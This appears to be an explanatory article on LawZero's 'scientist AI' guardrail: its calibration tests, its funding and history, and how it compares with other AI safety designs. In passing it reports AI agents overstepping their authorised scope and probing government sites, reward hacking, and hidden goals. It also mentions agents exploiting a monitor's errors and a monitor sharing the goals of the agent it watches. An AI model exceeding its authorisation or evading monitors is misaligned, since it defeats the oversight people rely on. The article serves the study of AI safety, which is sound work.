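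Xu et al. report that adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Ma et al. found that RLCR improved calibration but was noticeably less accurate than GRPO. They proved that, for an overconfident model, updates that increase accuracy partly conflict with updates that improve calibration. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced ECE from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidences cluster in a narrow range and that calibration rewards alone don't spread them out.

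These findings support LawZero's distrust of rewarding success, but they also show that reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward is a proper score. *FutureWorld* (2026) applied such a reward to real events, training forecasting agents on outcomes for eight consecutive days. It tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and the forecasts improved. For a scientist AI, consequence invariance would allow such training only on sealed forecasts.

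### Confident mistakes

A guardrail can fail badly even when its predictor is perfectly calibrated, because calibration measures only whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on average. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, and the evidence shows that 100 of them would certainly cause harm and the rest would not. A predictor that assigns every action a 1 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail that blocks only actions with a predicted risk above 5 percent would approve all 100 harmful ones.

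Bengio and colleagues therefore also require what they call epistemic caution: the predictor should rarely be confident when the true posterior is not. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an answer as a failure in either of two cases:

- The predictor's probability is above 1 − ρ/2, but the posterior is below 1 − ρ.
- The predictor's probability is below ρ/2, but the posterior is above ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, a stated risk below 5 percent is a failure if the posterior risk is above 10 percent. All 100 harmful actions are failures by this test, so the failure rate is 1 percent.

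The tolerance ρ has to suit the decision. With ρ = 0.1, a stated risk of 0.01 percent passes even if the posterior is 9 percent. Setting ρ to 0.02 would catch that error, but checking claims of one in a million would require a ρ of about two in a million. The proof that failures become rare covers any fixed ρ, but smaller tolerances may need far more training.

The proof also assumes convergence on nearly all the questions users will ask, so it guarantees nothing about any particular question. If one answer in 100,000 fails, ten million questions will produce about 100 failures. Bengio and colleagues compare such failures to an established scientific theory failing when an experiment reaches untested conditions.

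Measuring the failure rate is difficult because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for realistic questions. Real outcomes are an imperfect substitute, because even the exact posterior predicts them badly when the evidence is misleading. On small problems, such as causal graphs with five variables, researchers can calculate the exact posterior and compare the predictor's probabilities with it.

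### Questions without a known answer

Testers can check whether the predictor's answers are consistent with each other without waiting to see what happens. Suppose it gives a 2 percent probability that a dam will fail by 2080 and a 93 percent probability that it won't. These should add up to 100 percent, so at least one is off by 2.5 points or more, and the actual risk of failure could be more than double the stated 2 percent. The predictor also shouldn't give a higher probability that the dam will fail because of an earthquake than that it will fail at all, and rewording or translating the question shouldn't change the answer.

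These checks can find real faults. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that AI agents still sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident.

Bengio and colleagues also propose minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in only one respect. One pair might be "The dam's foundation is cracked" and "An inspector wrote that the dam's foundation is cracked". If the tester adds that the owner fires inspectors who report faults, the probability of the written report should fall sharply, while the probability of the crack should stay the same or rise slightly. If both fall, the predictor is failing to separate what is true from what people say. Such tests would matter most on subjects where the contextualized training data contain many claims and few measurements. Bengio and colleagues report no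 results from these tests.

Testers can also ask the predictor about the posterior itself. "The posterior probability that the dam will fail is below 3 percent" is a mathematical statement, and the data and the prior determine whether it is true. If the predictor puts the risk of failure at 2 percent but gives this statement only a 60 percent probability, its 2 percent estimate is unreliable, and a guardrail should use a wider margin.

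A predictor that fails a coherence test has something wrong with it, but passing is only weak evidence that its probabilities can be trusted, because a predictor that derived every answer from one mistaken theory would also be coherent. The minimal pair would also fail to detect a predictor that reports what a well-informed person would believe, because that person would know why the inspector kept quiet.

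The guardrail's estimates are especially hard to check because they compare the risk if an answer is released with the risk if it is withheld, and only one of those futures happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to observe what the change causes. The real world is much harder to predict than a game, but a predictor that couldn't answer causal questions about Freeciv would be a poor choice for a guardrail.

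### Searching for dangerous predictors

The tests so far examine one trained predictor, while the safety theorem's bound, C_bad × R_shell, covers every predictor that training might produce. R_shell describes how common dangerous predictors are among random networks with similar loss, and C_bad describes how much training can increase that share.

Bengio and colleagues suggest trying to refute a claimed value of R_shell by searching a narrow range of losses, preferably one where training often ends up, for predictors that are dangerous even with the guardrail in place. Finding many would show that the claimed fraction was too small. Deliberately building a single dangerous network would not refute the claim, because the theorem allows dangerous networks as long as they are rare.

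They also propose checking C_bad by testing whether, among networks with matched loss, features that affect training, such as the curvature of the loss, predict which networks are dangerous. If these features do predict danger, C_bad could be large. The check needs enough dangerous examples to reveal a pattern, so researchers would have to use a milder, more common fault as a stand-in for the real harm.

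A search that finds no dangerous predictors may have looked in the wrong places. Because it isn't a random sample, it gives no upper limit on the fraction that are dangerous. Repeated training runs provide somewhat better evidence because they directly test the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. If 1,000 independent runs produced none, the chance per run would be below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a claimed limit of one in a million is 3,000 times lower, and nobody will train a frontier-scale network even 1,000 times for a test. Testers could also miss a dangerous predictor that gives wrong answers only in conversations they never tried. Bengio and colleagues accept that certifying a small R_shell would require a structural argument or a reliable way to sample networks at a given loss.

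### Checking a one-in-a-million risk

Claims about very small risks need an enormous number of trials. If the true risk is one in a million per trial, the probability of seeing no harm in N independent trials is

(1 − 0.000001)^N

If the risk of harm were one in a million per trial, the chance of seeing no harm in 3 million trials would be about 5 percent. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the risk is no higher than that therefore need about 3 million trials without any harm. If one trial causes harm, they need about 4.7 million in total, and if two do, about 6.3 million. At 1,000 trials a day, 3 million would take more than eight years, and a harm like human extinction can't be tested this way.

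Engineers often avoid this by testing the parts of a system separately. If harm requires three safeguards to fail, each has a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the combined risk is one in a million. Showing that one safeguard fails at most 1 percent of the time takes only about 300 trials without a failure, so about 900 trials cover all three. But if a power cut with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring disables all the safeguards at once, the real risk is at least 1,000 times higher than claimed. Only about a quarter of 300-trial tests would include such a power cut.

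Even a test with millions of trials can miss a few badly underestimated risks. Suppose a predictor gives each of 3 million actions a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and is right about all but ten, each of which really has a 10 percent chance. Testers would expect three harmful outcomes, while the true average is four. Even if every estimate were correct, four or more would occur by chance over a third of the time, so the test would probably not reveal the error. An AI agent that found those ten actions and tried them all would have a 65 percent chance of causing harm.

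## Where the idea came from and who is building it

Most parts of the scientist AI are older than the plan to use them for safety. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. By then he was already working on what he thought these networks lacked.

### Reasoning, causes and sampling

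In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio noted that people can keep only a few concepts in mind at once but still make good predictions, because a sentence such as "if I drop the ball, it will fall" links very few things and is nearly always right. He suggested that networks should likewise pick out a few concepts at a time and represent knowledge as short statements about them. By 2019 he was calling for a move from "system 1" to "system 2" deep learning, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast intuition and slow, deliberate thought. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the same terms for the predictor's fast and slow answers.

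Around the same time, Bengio worked on how networks could learn causes. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021), he, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues argued that when the world changes, usually only a few causal mechanisms change. Suppose a model describes the altitude and temperature of towns, with ten levels for each. If it treats altitude as the cause, it needs 9 numbers for how common each altitude is and 90 for how temperature depends on altitude. In a flatter country, only the first 9 have to change. A model that starts from temperature and derives altitude also has 99 numbers, but nearly all of them would have to change.

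The scientist AI takes its causal models and its questions about interventions from this work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects a system that understands causes to handle unfamiliar situations better, and a guardrail will certainly meet such situations. But in 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues treated finding the right variables, such as the objects in an image, from raw data as a largely unsolved problem. The scientist AI mostly avoids this problem by using sentences as variables.

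GFlowNets started in 2021 as a way to generate varied candidate molecules. Because they sample in proportion to a score, they also offered a way to keep many theories instead of one. In March 2023, Bengio and Edward Hu combined these ideas in an essay, *Scaling in the Service of Reasoning & Model-Based ML*. It proposed essentially the architecture of the 2025 paper, with a world model and a separate network to answer questions from it. The essay was mainly about better reasoning, and the architecture only later became a plan for safer AI. Bengio still expects the design to reason better than ordinary language models, though no experiment has tested that yet.

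### The turn to safety

In his post announcing LawZero, Bengio wrote that he had long modeled his research on human intelligence, including the capacity to act. He changed direction in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that Bengio felt "desperate" at the time and had no idea how to solve the problem. Bengio also recalled showing a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil".

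His first proposal, in *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* (May 2023), was to use AI only to model observations and answer questions with probabilities, and to leave all decisions and actions to people. Such a system could learn without having goals or acting in the world. He also suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless they were proven safe. The essay did less to address the risk that an honest system could be confidently wrong about a danger.

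In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio addressed that problem by proposing to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm and reject any action for which the limit was too high. "Convergent" means that the limit should become more accurate as the system gets more computing power. The 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles turned this proposal into theorems about guardrails. Its rule for which theories to keep came from the cautious imitator that co-author Michael Cohen had designed with Hutter and Nanda, although LawZero now distrusts imitation as a method.

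The 2025 paper combined the pieces and argued against building agents, but it did not formally explain how a system could learn from human text without adopting the goals expressed in it, or why an imperfectly trained network wouldn't acquire a goal by accident. Bengio's launch post already treated what people say as observations of their behaviour. In a later talk, Bengio turned this into a separate pipeline for the training data, and the 2026 paper made it a formal requirement, along with consequence invariance.

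The 2026 paper also draws on older work on AI oracles, including a 2017 proposal by Babcock and colleagues to cut the link between an oracle's answers and their effects. Bengio and colleagues say that earlier researchers looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas they want to train the AI "within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The design takes the idea of training as the removal of inconsistencies from work by Oliver Richardson, the paper's second author, who had shown that many common training losses measure the inconsistency between a model's beliefs and its data.

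A predictor and an Explainer also replaced the network that generated whole theories. A likely reason is that the newer version is easier to build. Bengio stressed to 80,000 Hours that it can reuse the raw data and most of the tools behind today's language models, and that he doesn't expect it to take a decade. GFlowNets are less central as a result, though the Explainer still proposes the steps between a question and its answer, as Hu and colleagues trained GFlowNets to do.

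The biggest change is in the predictor's intended use. In 2023 Bengio presented the scientist AI as an alternative to agents. By the launch in June 2025 he also hoped to use it to design safe agents, and in the interview he called an agentic version the next step after the guardrail. That version would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said he could have explained this better earlier, and that the world is demanding agents. LawZero confirmed in its July 2026 press release that it was working on such extensions. They make the project more relevant to what companies sell, but the published theorem doesn't cover them. Bengio says similar mathematics will protect the agent, though it would have to hold even if the agent exploited the predictor's errors.

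### A nonprofit in Montreal

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. TIME reported that he had stepped down in March as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he co-founded, to focus on AI risk. Mila incubated the new organisation. LawZero's name refers to the "zeroth law" in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids robots from harming humanity or letting it come to harm.

Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding. The money came from Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the Future of Life Institute. The Gates Foundation later gave what The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* calls a major grant. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, philanthropists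 had given about US$35 million. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of the system (LawZero, 2026).

Bengio is LawZero's scientific director and its co-president with Sam Ramadori, the executive director. Iulian Serban leads research and development. In January 2026 LawZero announced a board and a global advisory council. According to Goldman, Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, which includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, also serve on the board or the council. Bengio wants them to help decide whom LawZero works with and how it shares its results, so that the technology doesn't become "a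 tool of domination".

Much larger sums came from governments. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September the two countries announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with the companies Hypertec and 5C.

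The ministers' statements are as much about national independence in technology as about safety. They also describe the system more confidently than the research supports. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that it "works purely on the basis of facts", but most of its training data would be records of what people claimed.

The money also complicates LawZero's position, because the organisation chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from both market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The two governments have now promised roughly six times what philanthropists had given. But Bengio told TIME at the launch that he wanted to involve governments in running LawZero, and he pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, as an example of what to avoid. Having two government funders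 makes it harder for either to dominate LawZero, but a change of policy in either country could still cost it a large part of its budget.

### What the money can pay for

TIME compared LawZero's first $30 million with the roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI in the previous year, more than 6,000 times as much. The cost of a single model is a fairer comparison. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The government funding is worth a little over US$200 million and also has to cover salaries and offices, so LawZero can't train a predictor at that scale.

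Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to demonstrate the method with hundreds of millions of dollars, then persuade companies to invest the billions needed to train a full-scale model from scratch. He would ultimately prefer a coalition of governments to control the most advanced systems, so that no single company or country has too much power.

The demonstration has two parts. In one, LawZero would train small networks, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. By a rough calculation, this is affordable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens require 6 × 10²³ operations. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $830,000.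 Even if the new objective needed ten times as much computation, the cost would be about $8 million. The comparison requires an ordinary model whose training data is public, which rules out most models. Olmo would qualify, and LawZero's researchers already used it in their study of disturbed activations.

In the other part, they would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues, without becoming less capable. Bengio said LawZero had already run into a problem with measuring capability. Most of the openly available models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable. Giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary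 fine-tuning would help separate the two effects.

### What exists so far

LawZero has published mostly theory so far. Its research page lists the 2025 paper, although it appeared four months before the organisation was founded. LawZero has since published the non-technical overview, the study of disturbed activations and the 2026 safety paper. Only the study of activations includes experiments on language models, and those experiments tested existing models rather than any part of the scientist AI. Bengio told Goldman in January that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. But the formal argument came out only in July, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. In the interview, he acknowledged that AI companies could hardly have understood the approach before he published the mathematics.

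The 2026 paper has 16 authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Four are from Arb Research, a research consultancy, and the other two are Michael Cohen at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Hyland at Oxford. No organisation other than LawZero appears to be building the complete system.

As far as LawZero has made public, it has not yet built the contextualization software, a predictor trained on its output, or the scaffold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. Fine-tuning an existing language model is the quickest way to build a capable enough guardrail by then, but Bengio has said that a predictor made that way would lose the mathematical guarantee.

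## How it compares with other proposals and what it could be used for

Other researchers have proposed building AI around an explicit model of the world. Their designs differ from LawZero's mainly in who writes the model and whether the system uses it to act.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the worst failures. It proposes that developers should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as engineers learned to do for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Bengio co-wrote the paper, which counts his early plan for a cautious scientist AI as an example of this approach.

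Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed-safe system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output of the AI.
- The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

For a self-driving car, the specification might require the car to stay at least one metre from any pedestrian. The world model would cover the car, the road and the ways pedestrians can move, and the verifier would have to show that a planned turn keeps that distance in every case the model allows.

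The guarantee can be no more reliable than the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that a warehouse robot never hits anyone, but the model has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step. By the paper's formula, the guaranteed minimum chance of no collision is then about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models run from level 0 to level 5, with causal models that experts have fully audited at level 3 and models with a proven link to the laws of physics at level 4. They place Bengio's 2024 plan, in which a network generates causal models, at level 2, or at level 4 if the models pass further checks. The 2026 predictor keeps its causal model implicit, so it looks closer to level 1, the level for trained simulators that nobody can inspect.

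The scientist AI also ranks fairly low on the other two scales. Its definition of harm, which is written in ordinary language and interpreted by a network, is at level 2 of 7. Its verifier, whose answer becomes correct only with unlimited computation, is at level 6 of 10, and the paper says strong guarantees need at least level 8. But the scientist AI can be applied much more widely than approaches that need a hand-written model. Engineers can write such a model for an aircraft's controls, but not for everything a chatbot's answers might lead people to do.

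### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and rules, not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It showed that the program had no bugs that would make it fail, but it didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

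Biology is even harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will be able to prove a new DNA sequence harmless any time soon. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

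*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. For example, a model might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a machine's temperature, without predicting the temperature itself. If that limit is correct, any safety conclusion proved from it is also correct. Operators can also compare the model with incoming measurements and switch to a simpler backup controller when the measurements contradict it. The guarantee then has to cover only the short time until the backup takes over.

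This is a good answer for machines with known physical limits, but it works less well for people. A commenter on that reply asked how anyone could build such a cautious model of human psychology. If the model allows for every way a reader might react to a message, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would approve very little. Bengio's cautious guardrail has a similar difficulty when it gives weight to too many theories.

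Dickson's DNA example is also broader than the near-term proposals from Dalrymple and colleagues, which included synthesis machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such machines are much more realistic, though they wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, argued that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter pointed out that proving a program does what its author wants is much easier than proving it harms nothing else. A program might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database through a series of ordinary requests.

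Formal proofs are therefore more promising for protecting a particular system from attack than for showing that a general AI is harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, people should also be able to build world models accurate enough for such proofs. But a guarantee has to cover every route to disaster, which is harder than understanding the single route an attacker needs.

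### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has moved in the same direction. Dalrymple started the programme in 2024, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on it. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

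ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do the work. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026) says that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

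Ammann has since taken over as director from Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

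ARIA's experience is a warning for LawZero, whose guardrail is also a kind of gatekeeper and would need developers or governments to adopt it. But the new tools could help LawZero. A scientist AI's scaffold is ordinary code, so engineers might be able to prove that no answer reaches a user without passing through the guardrail, though not that the predictor's estimate of harm was right.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

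Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also wants AI to learn a world model, but he wants it to use the model to act. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a system that estimates the current state of its surroundings, considers a sequence of actions, predicts the results and calculates their cost. It adjusts the actions to lower the cost, carries out the first action or first few, and starts again. The designers permanently fix some of the costs, which can include penalties for dangerous behaviour.

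For example, suppose a robot carrying soup chooses the route with the lowest penalty, which is the trip time in seconds plus 100 times the predicted probability of hitting someone. A direct route takes 20 seconds with a 30 percent risk, for a penalty of 50. A detour takes 35 seconds with a 1 percent risk, for a penalty of 36, so the robot takes the detour. If the world model wrongly estimated the direct route's risk at 5 percent, that route's penalty would be 25, and the robot would choose it. A planner searches for plans with low penalties, so it tends to find the ones whose dangers its model underestimates.

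In 2025 Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's approach and trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in laboratories it hadn't seen before. These tasks are far simpler than the ones Bengio worries about. LeCun is also much less worried than Bengio, and according to Goldman he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks.

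| Design | Source of the world model | Guarantee | Place of agency | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A network learns it from contextualized data | Conditional limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor | Code around the predictor | Theory and a small guardrail experiment |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Experts write or audit it, or a network learns it | Proof or limit on risk, relative to the world model | The AI that the verifier checks | Verified software and controllers for narrow uses |
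| Objective-driven AI | A network learns it, largely from video | No general guarantee | A planner that minimises fixed costs | Robot arms that plan simple tasks |

### As a replacement for agents

A scientist AI could replace agents for many purposes, since a doctor comparing two treatments or a city preparing for floods mainly needs accurate answers. If it were also more capable than current models, as Bengio expects, companies would have a commercial reason to switch.

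Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio answered that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might have less to lose by trying something different, and Bengio called this plausible.

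The main obstacle is that customers want AI to do work for them. A predictor can estimate which change to a program is most likely to fix a bug, but an agent can make the change, test it and try again. According to Goldman, Bengio said in 2025 that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck" and called the pressure to automate work irresistible. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, which is unlikely to have eased that pressure.

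Customers could turn a predictor into an agent by running it in a loop, even if the company that made it sold only the predictor. For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds calls AI that serves purely as a tool an unstable proposal. Replacing agents with predictors in general would probably require laws against some kinds of agents, so regulators would have to enforce those laws on users as well as developers. In narrower fields, such as medical advice, a regulator could more easily require a system that only answers questions.

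### Safe agents built on the predictor

The agent that LawZero plans to build after the guardrail would use the predictor's estimates to choose actions that are likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Its choices could depend heavily on how it combines the two. Suppose one way of updating a hospital's computers has a 90 percent chance of success and an 80 percent chance of keeping patient records safe, while a slower way has a 70 percent chance of success and a 99 percent chance of keeping them safe. If success and safety are independent, the first achieves both goals with a probability of 72 percent and the second with 69 percent. An agent that maximised this probability would choose the first, despite its 20 percent risk to the records, but an agent that excluded any action with a risk above 2 percent would choose the second.

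This plan gives up part of the original idea. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wanted to restrict both the system's goals and its ability to act, and an agent that updates hospital computers has a lot of both. The plan does keep honest estimates separate from openly stated goals. If a readable program chooses the actions, people can at least see what the agent is trying to achieve. But Bengio also spoke of training the predictor "in a modified way" for this purpose, and if that training put the choice of actions into a neural network, the separation would be much harder to check.

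The change also weakens one of the better arguments for the predictor, that training never pushes it to get around an imperfect definition of harm. An agent pursuing its user's goal would have a reason to get around that definition. The proposed agent resembles LeCun's in this respect, since his also relies on explicit objectives and a learned world model. The proposed agent's remaining advantage would be a more trustworthy model that reports its uncertainty.

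Bengio's more recent explanations fit the agent better than the predictor. In November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* quoted him comparing current AI to drivers who are rewarded for arriving early and slow down only near speed detectors. He would rather build AI that resembles a driver who wants to arrive but believes that God is always watching. That driver still has a goal, whereas the original scientist AI would make predictions without pursuing one.

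### As a safeguard on other companies' agents

The guardrail doesn't require companies to give up agents, so it has a much better chance of being adopted. Companies already use monitors to check their models, and Bengio hopes to improve those monitors with an honest predictor. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented LawZero's July paper largely as support for an AI that can watch and block the models its readers already use.

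The best argument for such a guardrail is that it could be independent of the agent. Wiblin expects companies to automate AI research and reassure themselves that the AI monitored itself and found nothing wrong. If an agent had the goal of getting a harmful action approved, a copy of the same model might share it. A separate monitor that missed 5 percent of harmful actions for unrelated reasons would still stop the other 95 percent. However, a guardrail fine-tuned from an existing language model could share some of the agent's faults.

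The main obstacle is making the guardrail capable enough. Bengio wants it to be at least as intelligent as the agent, but LawZero can't afford to train a predictor at the scale of the leading models. A weaker guardrail could still be safe if it blocked everything it didn't understand, much as a bank clerk can refuse a suspicious transfer without knowing how the fraud works. But if this caution gave each harmless action a 5 percent chance of being blocked, independently of the others, an agent would complete a 50-action task without interruption only about 8 percent of the time, and its owner would be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

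This may matter less when a company uses the guardrail only for rare, high-risk actions, such as running code on another organisation's computers. A person could review the few actions it blocks. Limiting the guardrail to such actions seems the most practical first use, and it doesn't require LawZero to match the best agents in every skill.

A guardrail also needs people inside the companies who are willing to install it. In *Transformer*'s *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave. He told CBS News that even safety researchers at these companies contribute in some ways to the dangerous race. Their departure might increase the pressure to slow down and give LawZero people to hire, but it would also leave LawZero with fewer allies in the companies whose agents it hopes to monitor.

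### As a research tool during a slowdown

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

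A scientist AI could help researchers use such a slowdown well. It could estimate whether a proposed safeguard would fail and suggest experiments to find out. Researchers could also use it to study whether safe agents are possible, instead of asking the models whose safety is in doubt. Bengio told Wiblin that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI is "the most crazy, dangerous bet". Speed also matters less in a slowdown, so people have time to check the scientist AI's reasoning and approve each experiment.

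But developers would have to build the predictor, and people would have to come to trust it, before the slowdown ended. The pauses of 2026 were too short for that. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Each pause also covered only one company's models, and its competitors could continue. A predictor that accelerates science could also accelerate AI research, so a slowdown would need rules about which research the predictor may support.

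A strict slowdown could stop LawZero's own system. Bengio told CBS News that the most urgent place to intervene is the computing power that companies use to train their next models. Training a full-scale predictor from scratch would require the same kind of computing power. A government that limited large training runs would have to either block the predictor or exempt it. An exemption would give other developers an incentive to describe their models as safety research.

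Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. He sees this agreement as necessary even if his method works, because he now thinks people using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than losing control of it. Guaranteed-safe AI has an advantage over LawZero's approach for such a treaty, at least in the areas it can cover, because rival governments could check a formal proof with a small program they both trust. They have no comparable way to check that LawZero's training process is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

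### How much time there is

In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman he was increasingly confident that the technical problem could be solved "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned AI became powerful enough to cause terrible problems. In April he told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. By November he expected serious danger sooner. He told CBS News that powerful cyber capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his view. LawZero had therefore shifted to shorter-term goals, starting with evidence that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking.

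ARIA's programme changed course for much the same reason. Mowshowitz writes that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not. If they do, LawZero could at best have a fine-tuned guardrail ready, without the mathematical guarantee that distinguishes its approach. Training a full-scale predictor from scratch would require either several more years of slower AI progress or a government or company willing to pay for it very soon.

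When Wiblin raised the possibility that the work would come too late, Bengio replied that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund the research alongside other approaches. But companies can't count on the research when deciding whether to train a more dangerous model, because they may have to decide before anyone knows whether the predictor works.
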